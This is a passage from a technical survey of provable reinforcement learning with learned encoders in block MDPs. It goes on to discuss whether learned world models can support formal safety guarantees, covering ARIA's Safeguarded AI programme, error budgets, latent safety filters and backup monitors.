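for some constant c. The estate has about 10^12 latent states, so the result is consistent with BRIEE's guarantee, which allows the number of episodes to grow with |S|. It generalises the lower bound that Song and colleagues proved for smooth value functions.

*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* uses a similar device in a long combination lock. The images are almost uninformative, so the agent must infer a hidden key of √H bits from rewards alone. With ordinary episodes, the number of attempts this takes is exponential in √H.

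### Which dynamics carry over

| Structure of the latent problem | Statistically modular? |
|---|---|
| Few latent states | yes |
| Low-rank transitions | yes |
| Known, deterministic dynamics | yes |
| Pushforward coverability | yes |
| Known dynamics with randomness | no |
| Optimal values linear in known features | no |
| Coverability under all policies | open |
| Many states that a bisimulation groups into few | open |

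Amortila and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each kind of structure restricts. An agent can't use structure in the values until it has a good encoder, and that structure is too weak to help it learn one. Restrictions on the transitions help more often, because they limit what the agent can see next. For example, if the dynamics and starting state are known and deterministic, the agent can compute the best sequence of actions in advance and ignore the images.

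According to Steier, when there are few latent states, learning the encoder adds a multiplicative factor but does not change the basic scaling. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) extends the work on low-rank problems to tasks in which the policy must also satisfy constraints, but still assumes that the true features are among the candidates.

Pushforward coverability is a general condition that includes few latent states and low-rank transitions as special cases. It measures how concentrated the outcome of a single action can be:

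C_push = max over h of min over μ of max over (s, a, s′) of P(s′ | s, a) / μ(s′)

where μ is any distribution over the latent states at step h. With few latent states, C_push is at most |S|, or 40 for the robot in its ten rooms. It can also be small when there are very many states. If every action scatters the agent evenly over at least a tenth of them, C_push is at most 10. On the estate, each choice leads to one definite place, so C_push reaches 10^12 at the last step.

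When C_push is small, it is enough to collect a number of episodes polynomial in C_push, |A|, H, 1/ε and the logarithms of the numbers of candidate encoders and latent models, apart from a negligible log log|S| term. The proof is difficult because a wrong encoder mixes up states in an unknown way. However, the probability that it gives a picture a certain label depends only on the picture's true latent state, so the average of any function of the wrong labels is a function of the true state. The proof constructs a limited number of random features from the latent model and shows that they approximate all the value updates the learner might need, even though the encoder's errors are unknown.

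It is still an open question whether ordinary coverability is also enough. The case of a few controllable latent states plus a background that moves on its own, such as passing cars, is also open. Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on distracting videos that are close to this second case.

### O2L: an encoder in front of any algorithm

Extra information during training can make the plan work for every class. O2L ("observable-to-latent") is Amortila and colleagues' general method. In each of T rounds, an encoder learner chooses an encoder using the data so far. A fresh copy of some latent-state algorithm then runs for K episodes, treating the encoder's labels as the true states, and returns a policy. At the end, O2L picks one of the T policies at random. Dreamer also alternates between improving its encoder and a policy that acts on latent states, but doesn't restart the policy each time.

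Suppose that the true latent states become available after each training episode, though not when the finished policy is in use. The expected shortfall from the optimal return is then at most on the order of

Risk(K) + H K log|Φ| / T

where Risk(K) is the shortfall of the latent-state algorithm after K episodes with the true states. The second term comes from counting mistakes. With the true states as labels, a suitable encoder learner makes about H log|Φ| mistakes in total if we count one episode from each of the T rounds. An average episode therefore contains H log|Φ| / T mistakes, and a round of K episodes contains K times as many. In a round without mistakes, the latent-state algorithm receives exactly the data it would have received from the true states.

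This covers any latent dynamics, including the estate, where one revealed state is enough to identify the shift. But the general bound still requires many episodes. If Risk(K) is 1/√K, an agent that sees the state needs 400 episodes for a shortfall of 0.05. For the same shortfall, O2L needs on the order of H log|Φ| / ε⁵ episodes, which is about 900 million when H is twenty steps and Φ contains a million encoders.

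O2L is computationally efficient if both the latent-state algorithm and the encoder learner are. The encoder learner in the proof uses exponential weights, which keeps a weight for every candidate encoder. This is feasible for a million encoders but not for all parameter settings of a neural network. Under coverability, ordinary supervised learning can replace exponential weights.

### O2L without revealed states

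Another version of O2L learns the encoder by self-prediction, choosing an encoder and a latent model together so that the model predicts the encoder's next label. Like the practical methods, it risks choosing an encoder that gives every picture the same label. In a combination lock, the model predicts such an encoder's labels perfectly until the agent first reaches the reward, which can take exponentially long.

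Amortila and colleagues address this with optimism. Their objective favours latent models in which a high return is possible, so it ranks a model that predicts a reward the agent has not yet looked for above one that predicts no reward anywhere. They also subtract an estimate of the unavoidable prediction error, much as BRIEE does. The theorem requires coverability and a model class rich enough to describe how the labels from a wrong encoder would behave. If Risk(K) is again 1/√K, the number of episodes grows as 1/ε¹⁴, so halving the permitted error multiplies the number of episodes by 16,384.

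Nobody knows an efficient way to carry out this version. Evaluating one candidate pair of encoder and latent model requires finding the best return achievable in that model, and the learner must search all such pairs for the best trade-off between this return and prediction error. Amortila and colleagues call the procedure "computationally inefficient" in the conference version of their paper. In the longer version, they leave open whether an efficient procedure exists and suggest that data from prior exploration might make the optimism unnecessary. Mete and colleagues' optimistic version of DreamerV3 adds a similar term and is practical to run, but it has no such guarantee.

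### Exploration can be harder than prediction

An algorithm can also need few episodes but far too much computation, as OLIVE does. Proofs of computational intractability are hard to interpret, because even ordinary supervised learning with neural networks is intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent usually works. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) therefore examines whether exploration would be computationally easy if prediction were easy.

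The matching prediction task is regression. Each example pairs a picture with a label of 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 depends only on the latent state. The learner must estimate that probability for new pictures. Any efficient method for finding good policies in block MDPs would also solve this task, so exploration is at least as hard as regression, and Golowich and colleagues show that it can be strictly harder.

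A two-step example illustrates the main idea. The latent state b is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the action a is 0 or 1, and the next state is b + a, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. To be certain of reaching state 0, the agent must choose a = b, so it has to read b from the image.

Each picture contains a random list of bits, a hint, and an encrypted copy of b. The environment makes the hint by summing b and the bits at certain secret positions, recording whether the total is odd, and flipping that answer with probability 1/2 − δ. Anyone who knows the secret can decrypt that copy, so every picture determines its latent state, as a block MDP requires.

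A learner with labels can find the secret by adding the label to the hint, which cancels b and leaves the sum over the secret positions. If δ = 0.01 and the labels match b 75% of the time, this sum is correct with probability 50.5%. An exploring agent has no labels, so it can only combine the hints from the two pictures in an episode. This also cancels b, because the agent knows its own action, but the result depends on two noisy hints and is correct with probability only 50.02%. In general, the advantage over guessing falls from the order of δ to the order of δ².

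Finding the secret from such sums is a standard cryptography problem called learning parity with noise. Golowich and colleagues assume that the time to solve it grows faster than any power of 1/δ. In the two-step example, random actions already reach each state half the time, so the example proves only that reaching a state as reliably as possible is hard. Their full proof uses longer episodes in which random actions fail. For any constant C, the proof constructs a family of block MDPs in which exploration takes longer than prediction by a factor of at least (H|A||S| log|Φ|)^C.

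They also prove that an oracle, a program that solves the regression problem, may be almost useless to the agent. In their construction, any two fixed sequences of actions lead to the same distribution over latent states. The agent therefore can't create informative labels by comparing what follows from different actions, so it has no useful regression problem to give the oracle. If certain encryption functions are secure, finding a good policy for a given reward then takes exponential time unless the regression is exponentially accurate.

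Three easier cases reduce to regression: episodes with one step, deterministic latent dynamics, and learning from recordings that already cover everywhere any policy would go. Dreamer 4 gets some of the advantages of the third case from human recordings, though their coverage is far from complete.

### Which prediction problems are enough

In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) identify the weakest oracle that makes exploration of block MDPs efficient. This oracle solves two-context regression, in which the label depends on the latent states behind two images instead of one. HOMER's task of telling real transitions from fake ones has this form. Rohatgi and Foster's variant of HOMER uses only this oracle and does not need HOMER's reachability assumption.

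The proof that nothing weaker is enough uses an exploration algorithm to solve two-context regression. It builds a two-step environment from the regression data, with x₁ and x₂ as the pictures and y as the label. The agent sees x₁ and chooses a number a between 0 and 1 as its guess of y. It then moves to x₂ with probability 1 − (a − y)² and otherwise to a dead end. A policy that reaches a particular latent state as often as possible must therefore guess y well on examples whose x₂ comes from that state. Exploration produces such a policy for every latent state, and ordinary regression then selects which one to use for a given x₂. The proof makes the mild assumption that the agent can always recognise two special states.

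Regression on single pictures is enough if the agent can return to any earlier picture, as in a simulator with saved positions. The agent saves a set of pictures, then repeatedly resets to a random one and takes a random action. A model learns to predict from the new picture alone whether it came from, say, saved picture 12 and the action "left". Because the agent controls the starting points, the model doesn't need the earlier picture as input. Together with the earlier separation, this is strong evidence that resets save computation as well as data.

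These results don't extend to all low-rank problems. Rohatgi and Foster show, under another cryptographic assumption, that the corresponding regression oracle isn't enough to learn them efficiently, even with resets. Low-rank problems are statistically modular, so a class can be learnable from a reasonable amount of data and still lack an efficient method based on simple prediction. Even for block MDPs, "efficient" means only polynomial time, and the exponents in the algorithms' settings are far too large for practical use.

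### Simulators that reveal the state

A developer who trains a robot in simulation can often read the true state from the simulator, as the revealed-state version of O2L assumes. A common way to use the true state is expert distillation, in which an expert policy learns with access to it and a student policy that receives only images then learns to imitate the expert.

*To Distill or Decide?* considers environments in which the last L observations and actions together determine the state. Without revealed states, learning can take on the order of |A|^L episodes, or about 17 million for a robot with four actions that must remember twelve steps. Revealing the states reduces this to a polynomial number. However, that polynomial includes the number of possible observations, so the theorem does not help with raw camera images.

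Distillation also can't teach a student to seek information that the expert is given. For example, an expert that is told whether the door is open never goes to look, so the student can't learn to look by imitating it. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that imitation can fail and gives a condition under which it works. This condition covers environments with deterministic transitions.

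*To Distill or Decide?* studies the case where images are informative but imperfect. In its "perturbed block MDP", a picture comes from the correct block with probability 1 − δ and from an arbitrary distribution otherwise. If the latent dynamics are deterministic, each further picture helps to confirm the state. A student that uses the last L pictures and actions then falls short of the expert by at most

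O(δ) + 2H √|S| (8δ)^(L/2)

For the robot with δ = 0.01, the second term falls from 5.7 with three pictures, which is too large for the bound to be useful, to 0.0008 with ten. The theorem assumes unlimited training data.

Random dynamics can remove this benefit. If the environment draws a new latent state at every step, earlier pictures contain no information about the current state, so a longer memory doesn't help the student copy the expert. The student's mistakes add up to an error on the order of δH, up to a maximum. Standard reinforcement learning can still do well here, because each step is a separate small problem. More generally, it has a bound that improves with longer windows of pictures, but its computing time is exponential in the window length L.

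The experiments used a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. In the first comparison, the student received three frames at a time and the simulator added no noise to the movements. When the student acted and the expert corrected it, distillation reached the best final performance on all three tasks, and did so faster than reinforcement learning from the frames. Training the student to copy recordings of the expert worked about as well for the walker but worse for the dog and humanoid.

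Adding random noise to the motors changed the ranking, with reinforcement learning beating distillation at the higher noise levels. More frames sometimes helped reinforcement learning but didn't help distillation. At a noise level of 0.2, students did better copying experts trained at some higher levels than copying the expert trained at 0.2. The gain was large for the humanoid and small for the dog. These experts may act more similarly in similar states, so a student loses less performance when it mistakes one state for another.

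### Whether natural environments avoid the worst cases

A practitioner could reasonably reply to these particular constructions that real buildings can be told apart by more than a misleading number and that cameras don't encrypt their images. On the estate, all million encoders remain equally plausible until the robot finds a reward, whereas ordinary images usually contain other clues. The success of Dreamer and MuZero also suggests that many tasks are far from the worst case.

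Exploration can remain hard when prediction is easy, which is why Golowich and colleagues compare the two. Even if neural networks predict well on natural images, some property of the environment or the training data must also make exploration easier. The theorems suggest several such properties: nearly deterministic dynamics, a small C_push, resets, or recordings that already cover the important situations. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* assumes reachability under every policy, which is less plausible because a locked door is enough to violate it.

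Researchers could test such explanations in simulators, where the true states are available. For instance, they could estimate C_push on the benchmarks that Dreamer and MuZero use and check whether it predicts which new tasks these methods fail on. *To Distill or Decide?* includes an early attempt of this kind, with mixed results. Networks trained to recover the true state from recent frames still made errors, especially early in the episode, so perfect decodability is probably too strong an assumption, although imperfect training could also explain the errors. The paper also estimates how much information a short window of frames loses compared with a longer one. The short window lost the most information on the dog task, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the best performance on that task.

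Even if researchers found a property that predicted success, they would still need a theorem with far more realistic numbers than BRIEE's. Developers would also need a way to check the property from the robot's own recordings, including for rooms it has rarely entered, because nobody can look up the latent state in a real building.

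## What this means for proving AI systems safe against a learned world model

An agent that plays Minecraft with a slightly wrong world model loses some reward, but one wrong prediction can make a safety proof based on the same kind of model worthless. The world model in the guaranteed safe AI proposal must therefore meet a much higher standard than the ones in Dreamer or MuZero.

### World model, specification and verifier

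Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model, or an upper bound on the probability that it does not. For the delivery robot, the specification might allow at most one fall down the stairs per million shifts of 1,000 steps.

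Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Their scale for verifiers starts with no quantitative guarantee and goes through various kinds of testing up to Level 8, where the tests come with a bound on how much of the state space they have missed. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, and Level 10 is a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees require at least Level 8.

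The scale for world models has six levels. The robot examples are illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A policy that imitates recordings |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Dreamer, trained on the robot's camera images |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people already trust | A network that proposes floor plans and rules for how doors and people behave |
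| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A floor plan and door rules that the building's engineers have checked |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | A braking model derived from mechanics |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | A motor controller that never exceeds a set voltage, whatever the camera shows |

Dreamer belongs at Level 1. A person can watch the video it predicts but can't audit the rule that produced it, because the numbers in its latent state have no agreed meaning. MuZero is even less suitable, because its model doesn't have to represent collisions unless they affect the reward. PCID learns a small table of transition probabilities that existing software could check exhaustively, but its latent states are unlabeled and its encoder is a learned function.

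Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to be interpretable where possible, because many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. A system can also combine models of different levels, such as a physical model of its brakes and a weaker model of the people around it.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest project to grow out of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs with £59 million. Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical safety guarantees in settings such as energy grids. In April 2025, nine teams received funding to develop such guarantees for safety-critical sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

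ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In November 2025, it cancelled a phase that would have paid a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning capabilities the programme needed. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of these capabilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models.

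It then dropped a planned call for projects that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. Existing projects on physical systems continue to their scheduled end. In the programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann writes that the direction also changed because international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027.

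These reasons do not include a failure of learned world models, but the change moves the main demonstrations to a field where engineers can write most of the model themselves. A proof about a program uses the definition of the programming language, which does not have to be learned from images.

### The error budget for one failure in a million

Suppose a developer wants to prove the robot's one-in-a-million limit using a learned model. One common kind of proof uses a certificate, a function B that gives every state a number between 0 and 1. B must equal 1 in every failure state, and it must not rise on average under the model:

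E_model[ B(x′) | x ] ≤ B(x)

If a robot that has fallen stays in a failure state, the probability that it has fallen by the end is at most the average final value of B. Under the model, this average can't exceed B(x₁), the value at the start. In the real building, it can rise at each step by up to the total variation distance between the predicted and the real transition. Let ε be that distance, averaged over the steps the robot really takes. Then

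Pr( failure within H steps ) ≤ B(x₁) + Hε

The term Hε also appears in the simulation lemma. Even if the proof shows that failure is impossible in the model, so that B(x₁) = 0, a shift of 1,000 steps requires the per-step error ε to be at most 10⁻⁹. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound allows one failure per thousand shifts.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved in the model holds for n real steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

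The calculation assumes that any error could send the robot down the stairs. Many errors, such as a wrong prediction about a lamp, are harmless, but a developer who wants to allow a larger ε must show that the errors are harmless.

For comparison, the system could be tested directly. If it fails in an episode with probability p, the probability of N independent episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^N. For p = 10⁻⁶, this drops to 5% at about three million episodes, or three billion steps. That many episodes without a failure would therefore show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁶ per episode.

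Testing the model as a black box takes at least as much data. In a deterministic environment, it also takes about three billion steps without an error to be 95% confident that fewer than one prediction in a billion is wrong. Random environments require even more data, since measuring a probability near one half to within 10⁻⁹, with one standard error as the margin, takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ observations.

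An accurate model could still save work when the developer changes the policy, but the recordings must adequately cover the situations the new policy visits. If the new policy visits some situations 160 times as often as the recordings do, the average error on the recordings must be below about 6 × 10⁻¹² to guarantee an average error below 10⁻⁹ under the new policy.

A model is more useful when people have reasons to trust it beyond test results. Dalrymple and colleagues give bridges as an example. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers don't need to test three million copies of a bridge, because mechanics also applies to bridges nobody has built. No comparable theory predicts where Dreamer's network will be accurate.

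### Why near-optimal return is not enough

BRIEE and the other provable algorithms don't provide the missing accuracy, because their theorems only guarantee near-optimal return. Suppose the robot earns 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, and its policy is guaranteed to be within 0.05 of the optimum. Its delivery rate could be up to 5 percentage points lower than the best policy's, and every one of those extra failures could be a fall. The best policy might also drive close to the stairs if this saves time and rarely causes a fall.

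The designer could instead give a reward of 1 for each shift without a fall. If some policy never falls, then any policy with a return within 10⁻⁶ of the optimum falls in at most one shift in a million. But BRIEE's sample bound grows as 1/ε⁴, which adds a factor of 10²⁴ when ε is 10⁻⁶, and even the best possible rate, 1/ε², adds a factor of 10¹². The robot would also have to learn about the stairs by driving down them during training.

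Even then, the model could be wrong wherever this policy doesn't go, so a verifier couldn't use it to check a different policy. The right guarantee for that is system identification, which requires accurate transitions under every policy. However, estimating probabilities to within ε generally takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, or 10^18 for an error of 10⁻⁹. The known proofs also assume realizability.

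### The objection, premise by premise

The case against proving safety with a learned world model has four premises:

1. A safety proof holds only in the world model.
2. The model must therefore be right wherever the system goes.
3. In rich environments, developers have to learn the model from data.
4. The learned models that work in such environments come with no assurance of this accuracy.

If all four are true, a proof about such a model is no evidence that the real system is safe.

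Both sides accept that a proof holds only in its model. Vinayak Pathak, writing about the proposal on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, objects that nobody knows what happens if the real world deviates from the model. Pathak would prefer a guarantee like those of learning theory, which hold for any distribution of data provided it is the same in training and use. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should expect the distribution to change, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. Pathak also suggests that the assumption of an unchanging distribution might itself count as a world model. Both kinds of guarantee need assumptions, so the disagreement is about which assumptions people can check.

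For a safety proof to hold in the real world, the outcomes the model allows must include what actually happens in every situation the system can reach, at least for everything the specification depends on. The model can be wrong about things that don't affect the specification, and it can be deliberately pessimistic. Developers can also limit which situations the system can reach, for instance by putting a gate in front of the stairs.

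Whether developers have to learn the world model depends on the domain. Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft controllers and parts of self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that writing one by hand may be impossible for systems that deal with human users, the economy or ecosystems. They suggest that language models could write the world model as a program that people can read and correct. Such a model would not be a black box, but they expect that making it predict accurately will be one of the main difficulties.

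The evidence for the last premise is strong. Dreamer and MuZero come with no bound on their errors, and MuZero's model was least accurate for actions its policy rarely took. DeepSPI's theorem covers only small policy changes, and its bound is very loose.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer a broader objection, that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. This works only if the uncertainty is accurate. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate models are possible. That is a reasonable answer to a claim of impossibility, but a capable planner may not need error rates as low as one in a billion, because it can observe what happens and replan, as MuZero does after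 every move.

They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing, for example, assumes that future conditions will resemble the test conditions. But an explicit assumption helps only if someone can examine it, which is hard when the assumption is a network with two billion weights.

### Models that allow for a range of outcomes

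A world model can describe a set of possible outcomes instead of giving each one an exact probability. To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check them all. For example, the model might assume only that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second. If a robot needs half a second to stop, it has to slow down early enough to stay at least a metre away from people, and the model doesn't need to predict anyone's intentions.

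The model no longer has to get each probability right to nine decimal places, but what actually happens must fall inside the set in all but about one in a billion steps. A wider set makes this more plausible but also makes the robot more cautious. To allow for a sprinter at 12 metres per second, the robot would have to keep six metres away from everyone, so it couldn't use most corridors. If the limit of 2 metres per second came only from recordings, checking it would again take billions of steps.

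ARIA's theory projects are developing languages for such models. The aim, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, is to "soundly over approximate" many application domains, meaning that the model's set of outcomes must contain the real ones. Ammann's thesis also calls for models with imprecise probabilities, such as a door being open between 20% and 90% of the time.

Some applications combine hand-written structure with learned parts. In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving example, experts write some components of the model, and others are learned from data. An ARIA team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is now building and testing solutions with industrial partners.

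These models describe positions, stocks or deliveries, but a robot with a camera still has to find the person in the image. A proof that the robot is safe therefore also needs an upper bound on how often the encoder misses someone.

### Safety filters in latent space

Some roboticists work directly from images and use a Dreamer-type model to prevent accidents, without proving that it will. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced latent safety filters for failures that are hard to describe in equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag.

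A classifier learns from labelled recordings to give each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the robot has failed. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates a safety value:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from z onwards. If V(z) is negative, failure is unavoidable. When the robot's ordinary policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent state z′. The robot carries out the action if V(z′) is above a small threshold and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be safest.

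These filters have a world model and a specification, but no verifier. V is a learned estimate, so it may be wrong even about what happens in the world model. The specification is also a neural network, and designers usually fix it in advance. *AnySafe*, by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, describes a filter whose specification users can change while the robot is running.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show how a world model's errors can make a safety filter miss danger. They trained a model on images of a simulated car that had never entered one of two forbidden areas. When the model simulated the car driving into that area, it wrongly predicted that the car would end up in a safe place outside. These predictions give a filter that relies on the model no basis for stopping the car.

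UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure. In tests, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 different starting positions.

| | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

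UNISafe halved the failure rate to 20%, but that is still 200,000 times the target of one in a million. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no guarantee for the whole system. Their calibration limits how often the filter treats a familiar transition as unfamiliar, but not how often it treats an unfamiliar one as familiar.

The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) added a slippery patch that made a simulated car go 1.5 times as fast as in the recordings. The disagreement score stayed low, and UNISafe failed to prevent a collision. The paper's filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. It uses recent errors to size a ball of plausible latent states around the next prediction, and acts on the lowest safety value in the ball. On the slippery patch, the errors grew, the ball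 expanded and the filter steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the ball's radius is at most

α + α_traj + ( max(α, 1 − α) + λ ) / (Tλ)

Here α is the target share, α_traj is the share tolerated when setting the largest permitted radius, λ controls how fast the radius adapts, and T is the number of steps. If α, α_traj and λ are all 0.05 and T is 1,000, the bound is 12%, or 120 steps, and an accident could happen during any of them. The theorem also requires the new run to be statistically similar to the calibration runs, which is doubtful if the calibration runs never included a slippery patch.

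*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) represents possible model errors as disturbances in latent space and accounts for them both when training the filter and when choosing actions.

### What the encoder hides from the filter

All these filters depend on the encoder. If it gives two situations the same latent state, a filter that sees only that state and the proposed action cannot treat them differently. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) groups similar latent states and actions into cells and counts the safe actions that share a cell with a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those safe actions to stop every dangerous action in the data.

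They compared three designs in a simulated task in which a ball has to get past a block. One left the world model unchanged and trained a separate encoder on safety labels alone. At the same calibrated level of safety, it refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. An encoder trained to predict the next latent state may have discarded information that matters for safety.

The calibration gives each recorded dangerous action a score for how dangerous it looks, then sets the threshold below nearly all the scores. A new dangerous action from the same distribution is then missed with probability at most δ. The method needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded examples, so δ = 10⁻⁶ requires at least 999,999.

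The theorem covers a single step and assumes deterministic dynamics and a backup policy that can keep the system safe starting from any recoverable state. Suppose it applied at every step and one in a hundred proposed actions was dangerous. Keeping the chance of any failure over 1,000 steps below one in a million would require δ = 10⁻⁷ and about ten million recorded examples. The developer could collect them in a simulator, but would have to show that the simulator's dangerous situations resemble the real ones.

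Mootz and colleagues also describe two theorems that come closer to a proof for the real system. Lutkus and colleagues showed in 2025 that a certificate in latent space can keep the real system safe if it leaves a margin proportional to the error of the latent dynamics. An earlier paper by Mootz and colleagues added a second margin for situations that the encoder merges. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have.

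### Monitors and backup systems

A wrong prediction is harmless if the system detects it in time and can still reach a safe state. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring whether the world model's predictions hold and switching to a trustworthy backup controller when they don't. Turning the system off instead may be dangerous, for example in a moving car. Ammann's thesis envisages proofs that cover the main controller, monitor and backup controller together.

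Separate safety layers can make the requirements much easier to meet. If a filter fails in one shift out of a thousand, and an independent sensor at the stairs also fails in one out of a thousand, both fail in the same shift one time in a million. The model behind the filter can then have a one-step error as large as one in a million, and about 3,000 failure-free shifts would be enough to test each layer directly.

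The calculation is valid only if the two layers fail independently. If low sunlight blinds both the camera and the stair sensor in one shift out of 100,000, the combined failure rate is at least ten times the target. A monitor that uses the same encoder as the controller is therefore a poor second layer, because one encoder error can make both fail.

Monitoring can help in practice even without a proof. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* describes agents that use their world model's surprise to recognise bad observations. In driving and safety simulators, this method preserved performance under several kinds of noise for both DreamerV3 and Cosmos, another large world model. It is designed for noise and faulty sensors, not for cases like an unexpected staircase, where the image may be clear.

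Dalrymple and colleagues note that checking a plan only ten steps ahead, then checking again, makes each proof easier. This doesn't relax the error budget by itself, because a hundred stretches of ten steps add up to the same 1,000 steps. Rechecking helps when it detects errors between stretches, while the backup can still act.

### Narrow domains and machine-written proofs

The best evidence that formal proofs can protect real systems comes from software. HACMS, an earlier US defence programme, used formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. According to Ammann, these components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. ARIA (2026) argues in its call for cybersecurity projects that such proofs can eliminate entire classes of attack.

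Even for formally verified software, the model can be incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which a proof about the software alone leaves out. Engineers can extend the model to cover the hardware because they designed that too, but nobody has a comparable description of everything that might appear in front of a robot's camera.

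Writing the proofs used to be a major obstacle. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that even simple software proofs required highly specialised work, and hoped that AI could take over much of it. AI systems now write very large proofs that a computer checks step by step. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* examines how far this approach can be extended to industrial software, and its projects run in eight-week sprints because the tools are changing so quickly.

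Because a small, trusted program can check the proof, people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. Ammann points out that they increasingly have to trust the specification and the surrounding assumptions instead. For a robot that learns from images, one of those assumptions is that its world model is accurate, which no proof checker can test.
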